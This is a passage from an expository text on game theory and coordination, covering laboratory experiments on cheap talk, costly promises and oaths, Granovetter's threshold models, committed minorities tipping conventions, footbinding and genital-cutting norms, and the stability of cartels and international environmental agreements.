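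A majority choosing 7 is a lenient standard of success for the minimum-effort game, where one low choice hurts everyone. But earnings also improved. No group without messages averaged more than $4.90 per person over the eight rounds, while the six successful groups with messages averaged between $7.26 and the maximum of $10.40. Aumann's argument applies to this game because every player would like the others to choose high effort whatever she does herself. Even so, 86 per cent of those who announced 7 in the first round then chose it.

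Messages helped mainly by keeping effort from collapsing. About 80 per cent of players chose 7 in the first round with or without them. In three of the four groups without messages, somebody chose 1 in that round and the others' efforts soon fell. Two groups with messages also failed. In one of them, effort fell to the lowest level and players earned $3.90 on average, less than in any group without messages. In both, many players announced 7 but chose something lower, and others announced the safe choice and made it.

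### When talk reaches only some players

The members of a partial agreement may talk mostly among themselves, or each may talk to only a few people. In *Communication, Coordination and Networks*, Choi and Lee (2009) studied groups of four players. Each player chose one of four actions, and they earned something only if all four chose the same one. Each action paid three tokens to a different player and one to each of the others. Before choosing, the players announced their intentions either two or five times, and each saw only the announcements of the players they were linked to.

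Groups of four that couldn't talk chose the same action 5 per cent of the time. With two rounds of talk, they succeeded 56 to 65 per cent of the time if everyone was linked to everyone else or if one player was linked to all the others (a star), but only 28 per cent of the time if they were linked in a line. The line and the star both have three links, but news needs three rounds to travel from one end of the line to the other. With five rounds, success on the line rose to 50 per cent, still below the 68 to 73 per cent of the other networks.

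A group may need few links if one person hears from everybody, but that person gains an advantage. When groups in a star network, where everyone else is linked only to the central player, managed to coordinate, they usually settled on the central player's favourite action, though less often after five rounds of talk than after two. If three of the four players agreed in the last round of talk, the fourth usually joined them. Choi and Lee ran only one session for each combination of network and length of talk, so small differences between the networks mean little.

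The kind of message also matters. In *An Experimental Study on the Effects of Communication, Credibility, and Clustering*, Charness, Feri and colleagues put subjects in networks of eight, with four neighbours each. Subjects had 90 seconds to exchange messages with their neighbours, then each played against one neighbour picked at random. The game was a stag hunt with a third action added, which gave the highest total payoff if both players chose it. But a player could never do better with this action than with either of the other two, so choosing it together was not an equilibrium.

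When players could send only the letter of an action, cooperation on the third action decayed almost as fast as when they couldn't talk. When they could write freely, well over 90 per cent of outcomes were cooperative, compared with less than 20 per cent when they couldn't. Letters alone worked in an ordinary stag hunt, so a bare signal may be enough to overcome fear, while overcoming the temptation to defect seems to take real conversation. The success of free chat also counts against a strict reading of the dilemma, in which promises change nothing, and suggests that some people care about keeping their word or reaching the best joint outcome, not only about the money.

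Free chat worked better in a network where none of a player's neighbours were linked to one another. Charness and colleagues' explanation is that neighbours who are all linked tend to pass a proposal back to people who have already heard it.

*Local Coordination and the Geometry of Social Networks* (Hutchcroft, Rospuskova and Tamuz, 2026) examines how far local talk can coordinate a large population. Players choose between two equally good actions and want to match their neighbours, but messages travel at most r steps. Players in a long line can divide themselves into communities of 2r + 1 people. The person in the middle of each community picks an action at random and tells the rest, who have every reason to follow. If messages travel ten steps, each community has 21 members and one link in 21 crosses a border. On average, half of the pairs at the borders match by chance, so about 2.4 per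 cent of all neighbouring pairs end up with different actions.

This doesn't work on a network that branches like a tree, because any community there has at least as many links to outsiders as it has members. Hutchcroft and colleagues prove that no cleverer scheme can avoid the problem. If a scheme that uses local messages leaves very few mismatches, the network can be divided into small communities with few links between them, and leaders could then do nearly as well. Many random networks can't be divided like this, so no such scheme can leave very few mismatches on them, whatever fixed limit is set on how far messages travel.

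The limit applies only if players have no reason other than talk to choose one action over the other. In the threshold game, everyone is better off if all join, so distant players might all join without hearing from one another. The result better fits a choice between rival technologies, where several local agreements can each succeed among neighbours and still leave the population divided.

### Making promises harder to break

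A promise that the speaker pays to make can convey information that a free one doesn't. Suppose Ann and Bob expect to play safe in Aumann's game and get 7 each, but Ann can pay to promise that she will take the risk. If Bob believes her, she gets 9 minus the price by keeping the promise and 8 minus the price by breaking it. If the price is between 1 and 2, paying gets her more than 7 only if she keeps the promise, so Bob has reason to believe her.

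Having the option to buy a message may be enough for players to coordinate, even if they don't buy one. Blume, Kriss and Weber (2016), in *Pre-Play Communication with Forgone Costly Messages*, used the payoffs of Cooper and co-authors and let both players decide whether to buy a message. Even a small price made most players stop sending messages, yet they could still take the risk together about as often as when messages were free. The most common choice was to send nothing and take the risk.

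The explanation relies on what each player can infer from the other's choices. Suppose a message costs 100 points, and both players expect to play safe for 800. If Ann unexpectedly buys a message, Bob can infer that she hopes for more than 800, which she can get only by taking the risk. If both instead expect to buy messages and take the risk, for 900 each, Ann could stay silent and Bob would infer that she was still taking the risk, since nothing else could earn her as much. The only outcome consistent with both inferences is that players stay silent and take the risk. When a message cost more than the 200 points a player could gain by using it, this reasoning no longer applied, and players mostly played safe.

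A dislike of lying can have the same effect as a penalty. Ann gains only 1 by lying successfully in Aumann's game, so she would be honest if lying bothered her by more than that. In *Coordination with Communication under Oath*, Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2018) tried to strengthen this dislike by asking subjects in Paris to sign a solemn oath to tell the truth during the experiment. They asked before the subjects knew what the experiment was about, and 54 of 60 signed.

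In this game, which was not a stag hunt, the receiver could take a safe €9.75 or rely on the sender. Relying on her paid €10 if she proved reliable and €3 if not, so it was worthwhile only if the receiver was more than 96 per cent sure that she would be reliable. The sender always did at least as well by being reliable, and she earned more if the receiver relied on her. She could announce her choice beforehand, and each pair met only once.

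| | No oath | Oath |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver relies and sender is reliable, without messages | 41.3% | 35.7% |
| Receiver relies and sender is reliable, with messages | 52.7% | 75.0% |
| Receiver relies, with messages | 59.3% | 77.3% |
| Sender is reliable, with messages | 80.0% | 93.3% |

The oath didn't help when players couldn't send messages, so it seems to have worked by making their words more trustworthy rather than by making them more cooperative in general. With messages but no oath, senders proved reliable 89 per cent of the time when receivers relied on them, which was not often enough to make relying on them worthwhile. With the oath, the figure rose to 97 per cent, which was just enough. The sessions with the oath mostly came later than those without it, so differences between the groups of subjects may explain part of the effect.

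A promise can also become binding gradually. In *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment*, Avoyan and Ramos (2023) had players of the minimum-effort game post the effort they intended and revise it when random opportunities arose. The effort a player had posted when time ran out became her actual choice. Early posts are close to cheap talk, but posts become more binding as the deadline approaches because another chance to revise is less likely. Groups using this procedure coordinated better than groups with ordinary cheap talk.

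A simpler procedure shows why commitment in steps can help. Suppose the players in the threshold game decide one at a time, in public, and can't change their minds. Once five have joined, the next player gains by joining. If four have joined and at least two players remain, the next player knows that if she joins, those after her will too, so she joins. The same reasoning extends back to the first player, who can join without any promise from the others, provided she trusts them all to recognize their own interests. In the contribution game, the last player defects whatever the others have done. The player before her can't change that by joining, so she defects too, and so on back to the first.

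## When a minority draws in the rest

Players who join publicly, one after another, can bring in a whole group if each looks ahead and trusts those who come later. But people often don't look that far ahead, and join once they see that enough others have. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, worked out how joining spreads among such people when they differ in how many others must join before they do.

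### A crowd of a hundred

A person's threshold is the number of others who must join before she does. Granovetter's main example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot. Someone with a threshold of 0 will break a window on his own, and someone with a threshold of 99 will riot only if everyone else already is. Thresholds differ because some people have more to gain from a riot or less to fear from arrest.

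Suppose the thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 starts rioting, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. Now suppose the person whose threshold was 1 has a threshold of 2 instead. The first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be second, so the riot ends with one rioter. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a troublemaker watched by solid citizens in the second, even though 99 of the 100 people are the same.

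The average threshold is 49.5 in the first crowd and 49.51 in the second, so average willingness is almost useless for predicting the outcome. It can even be misleading, because a hundred people who all had a threshold of 1 would be far more willing on average than either crowd, but none of them would start.

The same thing can happen when thresholds follow a bell curve. Granovetter kept the average threshold at 25 and varied the spread. With a standard deviation just below 12.2, about two people start unprompted and the riot stops at about six, because only about six people have thresholds of six or less. With a slightly larger spread, the riot has no such stopping point and nearly everyone joins.

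Whether a riot spreads also depends on who happens to be in the crowd. Suppose one per cent of a city's people have each threshold from 0 to 99, and crowds of 100 form at random. About 37 per cent of the crowds will contain nobody with threshold 0, and another 14 per cent will contain one such person but nobody with threshold 1. More than half of the crowds therefore produce one rioter or none, although everyone would riot in a crowd with exactly one person at each threshold. One failed campaign is thus weak evidence that people didn't want it to succeed.

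Real crowds are probably less fragile than this arithmetic suggests. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behavior makes the outcome less sensitive to the exact thresholds and so easier to predict. In the second crowd, for instance, the riot would resume if anyone happened to join slightly before their threshold was met.

### Differing thresholds in the stag hunt

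People in Granovetter's model respond to what they have seen others do, whereas players in a stag hunt choose based on what they expect others to do. To compare the two, suppose that the number of companions needed in the threshold game can differ from player to player, instead of being five for everyone as in the original, and that the payoffs stay the same.

If each of ten players will join only when enough others do, and the number of others they need runs from 0 for the first player to 9 for the last, everyone joining is the only equilibrium, even when all choose at once. The player who needs nobody will join in any case, the player who needs one other can count on her, and so on up to the last. This requires the players to know one another's numbers and to trust one another's reasoning.

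If the player who needed one companion now needs two, the chain breaks, just as in the crowd. But everyone joining is still an equilibrium, because each player would then have nine companions. There is now a second equilibrium in which only the first player joins, and the other nine may stay out simply because each expects the others to.

A very small agreement can repair this. Two of the players now need two companions each. If one of them makes a binding commitment to join, the other has her two companions and joins too. That makes three, which is enough for the next player, and soon all ten have joined. One commitment is enough here, compared with five in the original game, and the player who makes it ends up with 10 instead of 6. An organiser who knows at what point players stop joining may therefore need only one or two commitments, provided they come from the right people.

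Waiting to see what others do can also make people too cautious. If each of the ten players needed only one companion, they would all wait forever under Granovetter's rule. A player who acted on her expectations would join if she were 60 per cent sure that at least one of the other nine would. She would be that sure if each of the nine were only about 10 per cent likely to join.

### Growing a small group into a large one

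A minority finds it hardest to draw in the rest when one defector spoils the result for everyone. This happens in the minimum-effort game, where pairs usually reached the highest effort and large groups fell to the lowest. *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) tested whether a large group could reach high effort if it began as a pair and grew slowly. Each player earned 90 cents if everyone chose effort 7 and 30 cents if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 lost 30 cents.

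Each session had 12 students. In five sessions, all 12 played from the start. In the other twelve sessions, two students began and the rest joined later, nearly always one at a time, on a schedule everyone knew. In nine of these sessions, the waiting students saw each round's lowest effort, and the players knew they had seen it. In the other three, the waiting students sat in another room and joined knowing nothing about the earlier rounds.

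| How the group came to have 12 players | Groups | Lowest effort in each group, fourth round with all 12 |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 from the start | 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 4 |
| Grown, newcomers saw the history | 9 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 5, 7, 7 |
| Grown, newcomers knew nothing | 3 | 1, 1, 1 |

In the remaining group that had started with 12 players, the lowest effort later fell to 1. Three of the nine groups with informed newcomers kept it at 7 as they grew to 12 players, although it fell in two of those groups near the end.

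Newcomers evidently need to know how the group has been playing, and the existing members need to know that the newcomers know. All three pairs in the sessions without history had reached 7 before anyone joined them, but in each session at least six of the ten newcomers chose a lower number on their first turn. An existing member who suspects that an uninformed newcomer might do this has a reason to lower her own effort first.

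Slow growth failed in four of the nine groups with informed newcomers. The difference between these nine groups and the groups that started with 12 players is also statistically weak if each group counts as a single observation (p is about 0.1). In one of the failures, players came to expect the lowest effort to drop by one whenever somebody entered, and several lowered their own effort in advance, so a group can form a precedent about growth itself. In a further experiment, Weber let one participant in each session decide how fast to expand. All four managers expanded too quickly at first, but two started again more slowly and reached 12 players with lowest efforts of 6 and 7.

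In *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017) let players control how groups grew by allowing them to leave their groups or merge them. Large groups with efficient outcomes emerged in most of their communities. Small seed groups seemed to establish the habits of making the maximum effort and not panicking when somebody occasionally chose less. Most of the early doubters eventually adopted these habits. This supports Weber's finding, although larger groups had an advantage in this game that they lacked in his.

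### Committed minorities in the laboratory

Weber's newcomers entered groups that were already doing well. A group that has settled on something else should be harder to move. For *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round the members met in random pairs, saw a picture of a face and typed in a name for it. They earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't. They could see only what they and their partners had chosen, and they didn't know how large the group was. Every group soon settled on one name. The experimenters then brought in confederates who kept using a different name.

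In five groups, the confederates made up less than 25 per cent of the population and failed each time to establish the new name. On average, only 6 per cent of the ordinary members were using it at the end. In the other five groups, the confederates made up 25 to 31 per cent, and a majority adopted the new name every time, with final shares between 72 and 100 per cent. In one case, a group that changed had only one more confederate than a matching group that didn't.

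It is odd that confederates making up a quarter of the group were enough to draw in the rest. Both names paid the same, so a member did better with the new name only if more than half of her partners would use it, and the confederates were well short of that tipping size. A member who knew that only the confederates were using the new name would have kept to the old one.

The confederates succeeded because other members judged the whole group from a few encounters. Centola and colleagues model each member as choosing the name that would have done best against roughly her last 12 partners, and the model correctly predicted 80 per cent of choices. When a quarter of the partners are confederates, they make up a majority of a member's last 12 about 1.4 per cent of the time. She then switches to their name, and while she uses it, other members become more likely to meet a majority using it. When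 only 15 per cent are confederates, such majorities are about twenty times rarer, and the few members who switch go back to the old name before they influence anyone. If members remember more partners, they see a misleading majority less often, so the minority has to be larger, but in the model it never has to reach half.

The confederates had an easier job than most real minorities. They had no earnings at stake, so they lost no money from mismatches, and the other members had no attachment to the old name beyond the money. Using a version of the model in which people are biased towards the established name, Centola and colleagues predicted that the minority would need to be only slightly larger, but the experiment didn't test this.

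### Why groups keep a bad norm

In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) studied when groups would make a change they stood to gain from, whereas nobody in Centola's groups gained from the new name. The experiment had 1,020 participants in 54 groups, nearly all of 20 people. In each round, randomly paired players chose between blue and green. Everyone earned more from blue at first, so blue became the norm. After that, each player who still favoured blue had a one-in-ten chance per round of switching permanently to favouring green, and everybody knew this. Eventually, everyone would have been better off if the whole group had chosen green.

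However, two partners who chose different colours each paid a penalty, and a player's penalty grew with the number of people who had chosen the other colour. The first to choose green therefore paid the most. Let b be the gain from choosing one's favoured colour, p the largest possible penalty, and q the share of the group that chooses green. If the penalty is proportional to the share choosing the other colour, a player who chooses green expects to pay p(1 − q)², and one who chooses blue expects to pay pq². Green is the better choice once b exceeds the difference, p(1 − 2q). This happens when q passes ½ − b/(2p), the group's tipping threshold.

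Someone still has to move first, and a player may be willing to do so before the group reaches the threshold if she thinks her example will speed up the change. In the model of Andreoni and colleagues, a player who expects to bring the change forward by g rounds will choose green once she sees a share of only ½ − (1 + g)b/(2p) doing so. When that share falls to zero, she will start by herself. The table shows how much influence she would have to expect before starting alone in three versions of the experiment.

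| Tipping threshold | Gain b as a share of the largest penalty p | Rounds by which a first mover must expect to speed up the change |
|---|---|---|
| 43% | 14% | 6.1 |
| 30% | 40% | 1.5 |
| 23% | 54% | 0.9 |

People might plausibly expect their own example to bring the change forward by one round, but few would expect six. With reasonable assumptions about such beliefs, the model predicts that groups will change if the threshold is below about 35 per cent and will stay with blue if it is much higher. Andreoni and colleagues report that the prediction was right for 96 per cent of groups. People who moved first tended to tolerate risk more and dislike conformity more.

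In one version, the players set the penalties themselves and set them so high that they stayed stuck on blue. Efferson (2021), in *Policy to activate cultural change to amplify policy*, a commentary on the experiment, points out that staying on blue spared them the short-run cost of mismatched pairs during a change but cost them much more in the long run.

Other versions kept the threshold at 43 per cent and tried to change what players expected. Instant information about everyone's choices had no effect, apparently because it mostly showed people choosing blue. Information about how preferences had shifted made change more likely, and so did a poll asking players which colour they would prefer. The poll may have worked by giving players a public moment when they could all expect one another to switch colour. It can't have told them much about how fast preferences were shifting, because they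 had known that all along.

Smaller groups of ten also changed more often, but their changes took so long and involved so many mismatches that average earnings were especially low. A group can therefore change without its members becoming better off in the time they have. A bonus for early movers, paid only if the change succeeded, had unpredictable results, with half of the groups changing and half keeping blue. Efferson observes that the bonus encouraged people who were already inclined to move but not the reluctant ones, whom the group also needed.

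### Why there is no single critical share

In Centola's experiment, a minority of 25 per cent was enough to draw in the rest, though Centola and colleagues caution that this figure is not universal. In the model behind the blue and green game, the threshold ranges from 23 to 43 per cent, depending on the gains and penalties.

Payoffs are one reason a minority can draw in the rest. Ye, Zino and Cao (2026), in *Awareness in collective decision-making*, describe a game in which each player wants to match her neighbours. The payoff is 1 for a match on the old practice, 1 + a for a match on the new one, and 0 for a mismatch. The new practice is a player's best reply once a share of at least 1/(2 + a) of her neighbours have adopted it. This threshold is half if matching on either practice has the same payoff, 40 per cent if the new one's payoff is 50 per cent higher, and a third if it is twice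 as high.

Each player responds to the share among her own neighbours, so the result also depends on who is connected to whom. Suppose the new practice is twice as good, and a fifth of all the people in two equally large villages, with no contact between them, have committed to it. If the committed people are spread evenly, they make up only 20 per cent of everyone's neighbours, and neither village changes. If they all live in the same village, they make up 40 per cent of it, and the rest of that village follows. The other village may then keep the old practice indefinitely. In this game, any group can keep the old practice if each member has at least two thirds of her links inside the group.

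Friendship has similar effects in Granovetter's crowd. Suppose a person with a threshold of 50 per cent sees 48 of 100 people rioting. She knows 20 of the 100, and 15 of those friends are rioting. If she gives friends twice the weight of strangers, she perceives 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, and joins. In computer simulations of the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, such ties usually stopped the chain reaction, and the most common result was a single rioter. Centola and colleagues let everyone meet everyone, so their experiment could not test the effect of clusters of friends.

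Moving early can be too harmful for a committed minority to start a change. Efferson gives the example of Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on 3 September 1967. All drivers had to stop at 4:50 in the morning, cross over slowly and set off again at 5:00. A determined quarter of drivers could hardly have started this by themselves. There may also be no tipping point if people value a practice because it sets them apart. Efferson's example is mask-wearing in a pandemic, where if one group rejects masks because the other group wears them, each new wearer in the second group makes masks less attractive to the first.

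In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found that among artificial agents run by language models, a committed 3 per cent of the group could replace one convention with another, but the reverse change took more than 63 per cent.

### Footbinding and female genital cutting

The best-known historical case for tipping by pledge is the end of footbinding in China. Families bound their daughters' feet for centuries, and then the practice largely disappeared within about a generation. In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, Gerry Mackie (1996) explained both its persistence and its collapse as those of a marriage-market convention. As long as other families insisted on bound feet, a family that left its daughter's feet unbound might not find her a husband, so no family could safely stop alone, even if most would have been glad for everyone to stop.

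Reformers set up associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women whose feet were bound. The promise about sons makes such a group viable because it provides husbands for the members' daughters. An association needs enough families for their children to marry one another, but that number need not rise with the number of outside families who still bind. Once the association is large enough, an outside family can join without ruining its daughter's marriage prospects, so the association can keep growing. Mackie argued that the same kind of convention upheld female genital cutting in parts of Africa, and that similar pledges could end it.

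The speed of the collapse fits this account but doesn't prove it. In *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017), Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates connect footbinding with the handwork that girls did at home, such as spinning, and its decline with the arrival of factory-made goods. If the reason for binding weakened for most families at about the same time, the practice could have collapsed without any pledges. Both causes may have contributed, since a family with less reason to bind would stop after fewer others had stopped. Separating the two would require comparing places that had associations with similar places that had none.

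*Female Genital Cutting Is Not a Social Coordination Norm* (Efferson, Vogt and colleagues, 2015) tested the marriage-market account on data from 45 communities in Sudan. If families mainly want to match their neighbours, nearly all the families in a community should cut their daughters or nearly none should. Instead, rates of cutting varied smoothly across communities, and families that cut lived alongside families that didn't.

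This is strong evidence against a convention among identical families, but it could be consistent with a convention among families with different thresholds. Suppose ten families will stop cutting once 0, 1, 2, 3, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 9 others have stopped. The first four stop and the rest keep cutting. In another village with slightly different thresholds, two families might stop, or seven. A survey of many such villages would find every rate from low to high, even though nearly every family's decision depended on what its neighbours did.

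A second reply is that the village may not be the group that coordinates. Families may marry within a kin group or across several villages, so a village's overall rate can mix people who are coordinating with different partners. Those partners may not be future in-laws at all. Bettina Shell-Duncan and colleagues (2011) studied cutting in Senegal and the Gambia and found little sign that it depended on marriage prospects. It seemed to matter more for a young woman's acceptance among other women, particularly older ones.

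These replies preserve the idea that families influence one another, but they weaken the claim that a pledge by some will bring in all the rest. In the village of ten, four families have stopped and two more are about to sign a pledge. If those two have thresholds of 6, nobody follows, because the next family needs seven. If they are the two most reluctant, with thresholds of 9, all the others follow. The easiest families to recruit are the least useful ones here. Efferson's commentary describes the general trade-off between interventions that work mainly on the people they reach directly and those that work mainly through their effect on everybody else.

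### When defectors do the tipping

These mechanisms can work even when the new behaviour is no better than the old. Centola's confederates overturned a convention that already worked well, and Centola and colleagues suggest that governments could use planted accounts in the same way to shift opinion online.

Suppose everyone in the threshold game is joining and getting 10. If five players commit to defecting, the other five can't reach the six they need, so their best choice is to defect too. With only four committed defectors, the other six can still succeed, but they must all join. Each then has to be about 90 per cent sure that each of the others will join, compared with 54 per cent if nobody had committed to defecting.

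In general, if success requires k players out of n, it takes k − 1 committed joiners to move the group to the good outcome and n − k + 1 committed defectors to move it away. These numbers add up to n, so the more committed joiners are needed to reach the good outcome, the fewer committed defectors are needed to end it.

| Players needed out of ten | Committed joiners who tip the group in | Committed defectors who tip it out |
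|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 | 8 | 2 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 |

Defectors in the threshold game also hurt themselves, falling from 10 to 6, so they would need a motive from outside the game. The seller of the old technology might pay them. Five players would be willing to defect for slightly more than 4 each, a little over 20 in all, and the total payoff of the ten would drop by 40 before counting the payments. Paying five players to start the move in the other direction costs 30. Destroying the good outcome is cheaper here because a defector keeps a safe 6, while someone who joins too early risks getting nothing.

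When thresholds differ, how many people follow a defector depends on the defector's threshold. Suppose all 100 people in Granovetter's first crowd have joined, anyone may leave again, and one person leaves for good. If her threshold was 99, nobody follows. If it was 50, the person with threshold 99 now sees only 98 others and leaves, then the person with threshold 98 leaves, and so on down to 51. The 50 people with lower thresholds stay. If the person who leaves is the one who joined first, with threshold 0, everyone else eventually leaves too. Granovetter mentions that such a "reverse bandwagon" can happen when people drift from one crowd to another.

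Experiments on merged groups show that players can lower a successful group's effort even when they are free to raise their own. Knez and Camerer merged pairs of small groups that had played a minimum-effort game separately, and 80 per cent of the merged groups ended at the lowest effort. Fehr (2011), in *The Persistence of "Bad" Precedents and the Need for Communication*, combined groups of three that had done well with groups of three that had done worse, after telling each how the other had played. Players from the worse groups raised their efforts at first, but most of the merged groups still had a poor outcome. None of these players had committed to low effort, and a few players who had made that commitment would presumably do at least as much damage.

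Most merged groups reached the best outcome if their members could announce their intentions before each choice. When players could vote on whether to pay a small fee for such announcements, only about half voted to pay. Players from the successful groups were especially likely to vote against paying, apparently because they had never seen coordination fail. Groups without announcements mostly did badly, but when some of them could play the second part again, only 28 per cent of the players were willing to pay.

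## When outsiders profit from staying out

In the contribution game, no committed group can draw in the outsiders, but an agreement can still benefit its members. How large the agreement can be depends on whether members want to stay when outsiders get the same benefit without contributing.

### Cartels and their outsiders

Economists studied this problem in cartels before they studied it in treaties. Firms that agree to sell less can push up the price, but a firm outside the agreement gets the higher price too and can sell as much as it likes. George Stigler wrote in 1950 that someone promoting a merger could expect from each firm "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

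Some cartels can survive even when outsiders profit from staying out, as d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues showed in *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (1983). In their model, several identical firms form a cartel and set the price that maximises their joint profit, while the other firms take that price as given. The cartel is stable if no member would earn more by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider would earn more by joining (external stability). In deciding whether to leave or join, each firm takes into account that the cartel would change its price as a result.

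In one of their examples, demand falls steadily as the price rises, and a firm's costs rise with the square of its output. The table gives the results for ten firms, with profits scaled so that each firm earns 100 without a cartel.

| Firms in the cartel | Profit of each member | Profit of each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 100 |
| 2 | 101.0 | 102.0 |
| 3 | 102.3 | 104.7 |
| 4 | 104.2 | 108.5 |
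| 9 | 125.4 | 157.2 |
| 10 | 133.3 | – |

Outsiders always earn more than members. But a member of a cartel of three who left would earn 102.0 outside a cartel of two, slightly less than the 102.3 she has now, because the price would fall. An outsider who entered would go from 104.7 to 104.2. Three is therefore the stable size. The stable cartel raises its members' profits by about 2 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if all ten firms took part. (The firms' customers lose either way, so "everyone" here means only the firms.)

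The proof that a stable cartel always exists starts with a cartel of one firm, which earns at least as much as it would with no cartel because it can always leave the price where it was. Other firms then join one at a time until no outsider would gain by joining. Since the firms are identical, any member that left would be in the same position as the last firm to join was before joining, and that firm preferred to be inside. No member would therefore gain by leaving, so the cartel is stable.

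The argument doesn't show that the stable cartel is large. In the example it has three members whenever the industry has at least four firms, so in an industry of a thousand it has little effect. If there are so many firms that one leaving the cartel doesn't change the price, no cartel is stable.

### The stable size in the contribution game

To find a stable size, we need to know what a group of any given size would do. Chakrabarti, Gilles and Lazarova (2018), in *Partial cooperation in strategic multi-sided decision situations*, call this outcome a partial cooperative equilibrium. The insiders have a binding agreement to choose some of their actions to maximise their combined payoff, given what everyone else does. Each insider makes her own best reply in matters the agreement doesn't cover, as does each outsider in all matters. The definition takes the membership as given, and the two stability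 conditions then determine whether anyone would want to change it.

In the contribution game, the insiders join if there are at least three of them, the viable size. Smaller groups do nothing, and outsiders always defect.

A group of three is stable, with each member getting 1 and each outsider getting 9. If one member left, the other two would lose by continuing, so they would stop and she would get 0. (As before, she would gain by leaving if the other two were bound to continue.) If a fourth player joined, she would get 4 instead of 9. A group of four is therefore not stable, since a member who left would get 9 while the other three continued. With a group of three, the total payoff is 66, out of a possible 220.

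Everyone staying out is also stable in a weak sense, because a single player gains nothing by forming a group of one. *Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements* (Karp and Sakamoto, 2018) excludes this case by assuming that an indifferent player enters.

A player who looks more than one step ahead may stay in a larger group. If one of six insiders left, the remaining five would not be a stable group, so she might expect two more to follow, leaving three. She would then get 9, but she gets 10 as one of the six, so she stays. A group of nine holds together for the same reason, because a member who left would expect to end up outside a group of six, with 18 instead of 19. A group of ten does not hold together, because a member who left would get 27 outside a stable group of nine, compared with 22 inside. The case for pessimism about agreements therefore depends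 partly on whether players expect one departure to lead to others.

### Large agreements that gain little

The stable size changes with the value of a contribution. In the original game, each contribution gives every player 3. The table varies this amount and keeps the cost at 8.

| Value of a contribution to each player | Stable size | Each insider | Each outsider | One more insider would get | Total | Total if all ten join |
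|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 8 | 0.8 | 8.8 | 1.9 | 24 | 30 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 4 | 66 | 220 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 7 | 84 | 420 |

The stable size of a group is the cost of contributing divided by the value of a contribution, rounded up to a whole number. When contributions are worth little, a group needs eight members to be worthwhile, and each member knows it would collapse if she left. Two players are enough when contributions are worth a lot, so they go ahead by themselves and nobody else has a reason to join.

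Barrett is best known for describing this pattern in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). He studied treaties that no outside authority can enforce and found that they can do little when many countries share a resource. Karp and Sakamoto group his paper with others of the time that found large, effective agreements least likely when the potential gains were largest. In the contribution game with a hundred players, the stable group still has three members and achieves 3 per cent of the possible gain.

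"Gaining little" here means gaining little of what was possible. In the table, the group of two adds 84 to the total and the group of eight adds only 24, but the group of two leaves much more of the possible gain unrealized.

The later paper *A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett, 1998) examines how many countries can sustain full cooperation in a dilemma of this kind. The number depends on the problem, and can be fewer than three or as many as 200. In the contribution game, for example, if a contribution is worth 5 to each player, two players will join but a third would stay out. If it is worth 0.0401, all 200 players can join, because contributing would not be worthwhile for only 199, but each player gains only 0.02.

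### Other costs and other beliefs

The rule that agreements are small when they matter most depends on the shape of the costs. Karp and Sakamoto consider players who choose how much to do, not just whether to join or defect. If the cost rises with the square of a player's effort, a stable agreement has three members however valuable the effort is, even though doubling that value quadruples the possible gain. If costs rise more steeply than the square, a stable agreement has two members, and if they rise almost in proportion to effort, nearly everyone takes part. Karp and Sakamoto conclude that there is no general link between how much players could gain from cooperating and how much they cooperate. They also cite a 2013 paper by Karp and Simon for the view that relaxing the special assumptions of the early models might reverse those models' pessimistic conclusions.

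With squared costs, the reply is a stronger objection to the rule than to the pessimism. Suppose each unit of effort gives 1 to each of ten players, and an effort of x costs the player who makes it x²/2. Without an agreement, the total payoff is 95. A stable group of three raises it to 143, and full cooperation would raise it to 500.

Karp and Sakamoto's own case for larger agreements depends on what countries expect from further negotiation. In their model, each country can reopen the agreement in every period. If one does, the agreement ends and the countries negotiate a new one, without knowing who will be in it. A country that leaves a large agreement may free-ride on the next one, but it may end up in a small agreement that soon breaks up. A large agreement can last if its members find this gamble unattractive.

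The countries must therefore not be too hopeful about the next round, or they would abandon a good agreement. But if one country stays out of a large agreement, the others need enough hope to give up the slightly smaller one and try again, since otherwise the country that stayed out could free-ride on it indefinitely. Karp and Sakamoto call this balance "sober optimism". Their model allows many different beliefs, so it shows that large agreements are possible but doesn't predict how often they will form.

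### Paying outsiders to enter

Three insiders in the contribution game would benefit if a fourth player joined. Her entry would raise each insider's payoff by 3, or 9 in total, so they could pay her the slightly more than 5 she would need to join and still come out ahead. But each of the original three would then get about 2.3, and any of them could get 9 by leaving while the other three stayed in.

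Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco prove a general version of this in a 1993 paper, reprinted in FEEM's *Coalitions and Networks*. A stable group can't expand by using its own gains to pay outsiders to join unless some of the players commit to cooperating. Nobody has a reason to leave a stable group, but once it grows, members gain by leaving, and paying the newcomers increases that gain.

A commitment by only some of the players can be enough to get everyone to join. Suppose the original three bind themselves to join whatever happens and pay each of the other seven slightly more than 5 to join. The payments total about 35, while the seven extra contributions are worth 63 to the three. Each of the three ends up with about 10 instead of 1, and each of the seven gets slightly more than the 27 she would get by staying out while the other nine joined. The total rises from 66 to 220. The three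 who commit get the least, so each player would rather be one of the seven. Players might delay an agreement for a long time while they wait for somebody else to commit.

### Making it costly to stay out

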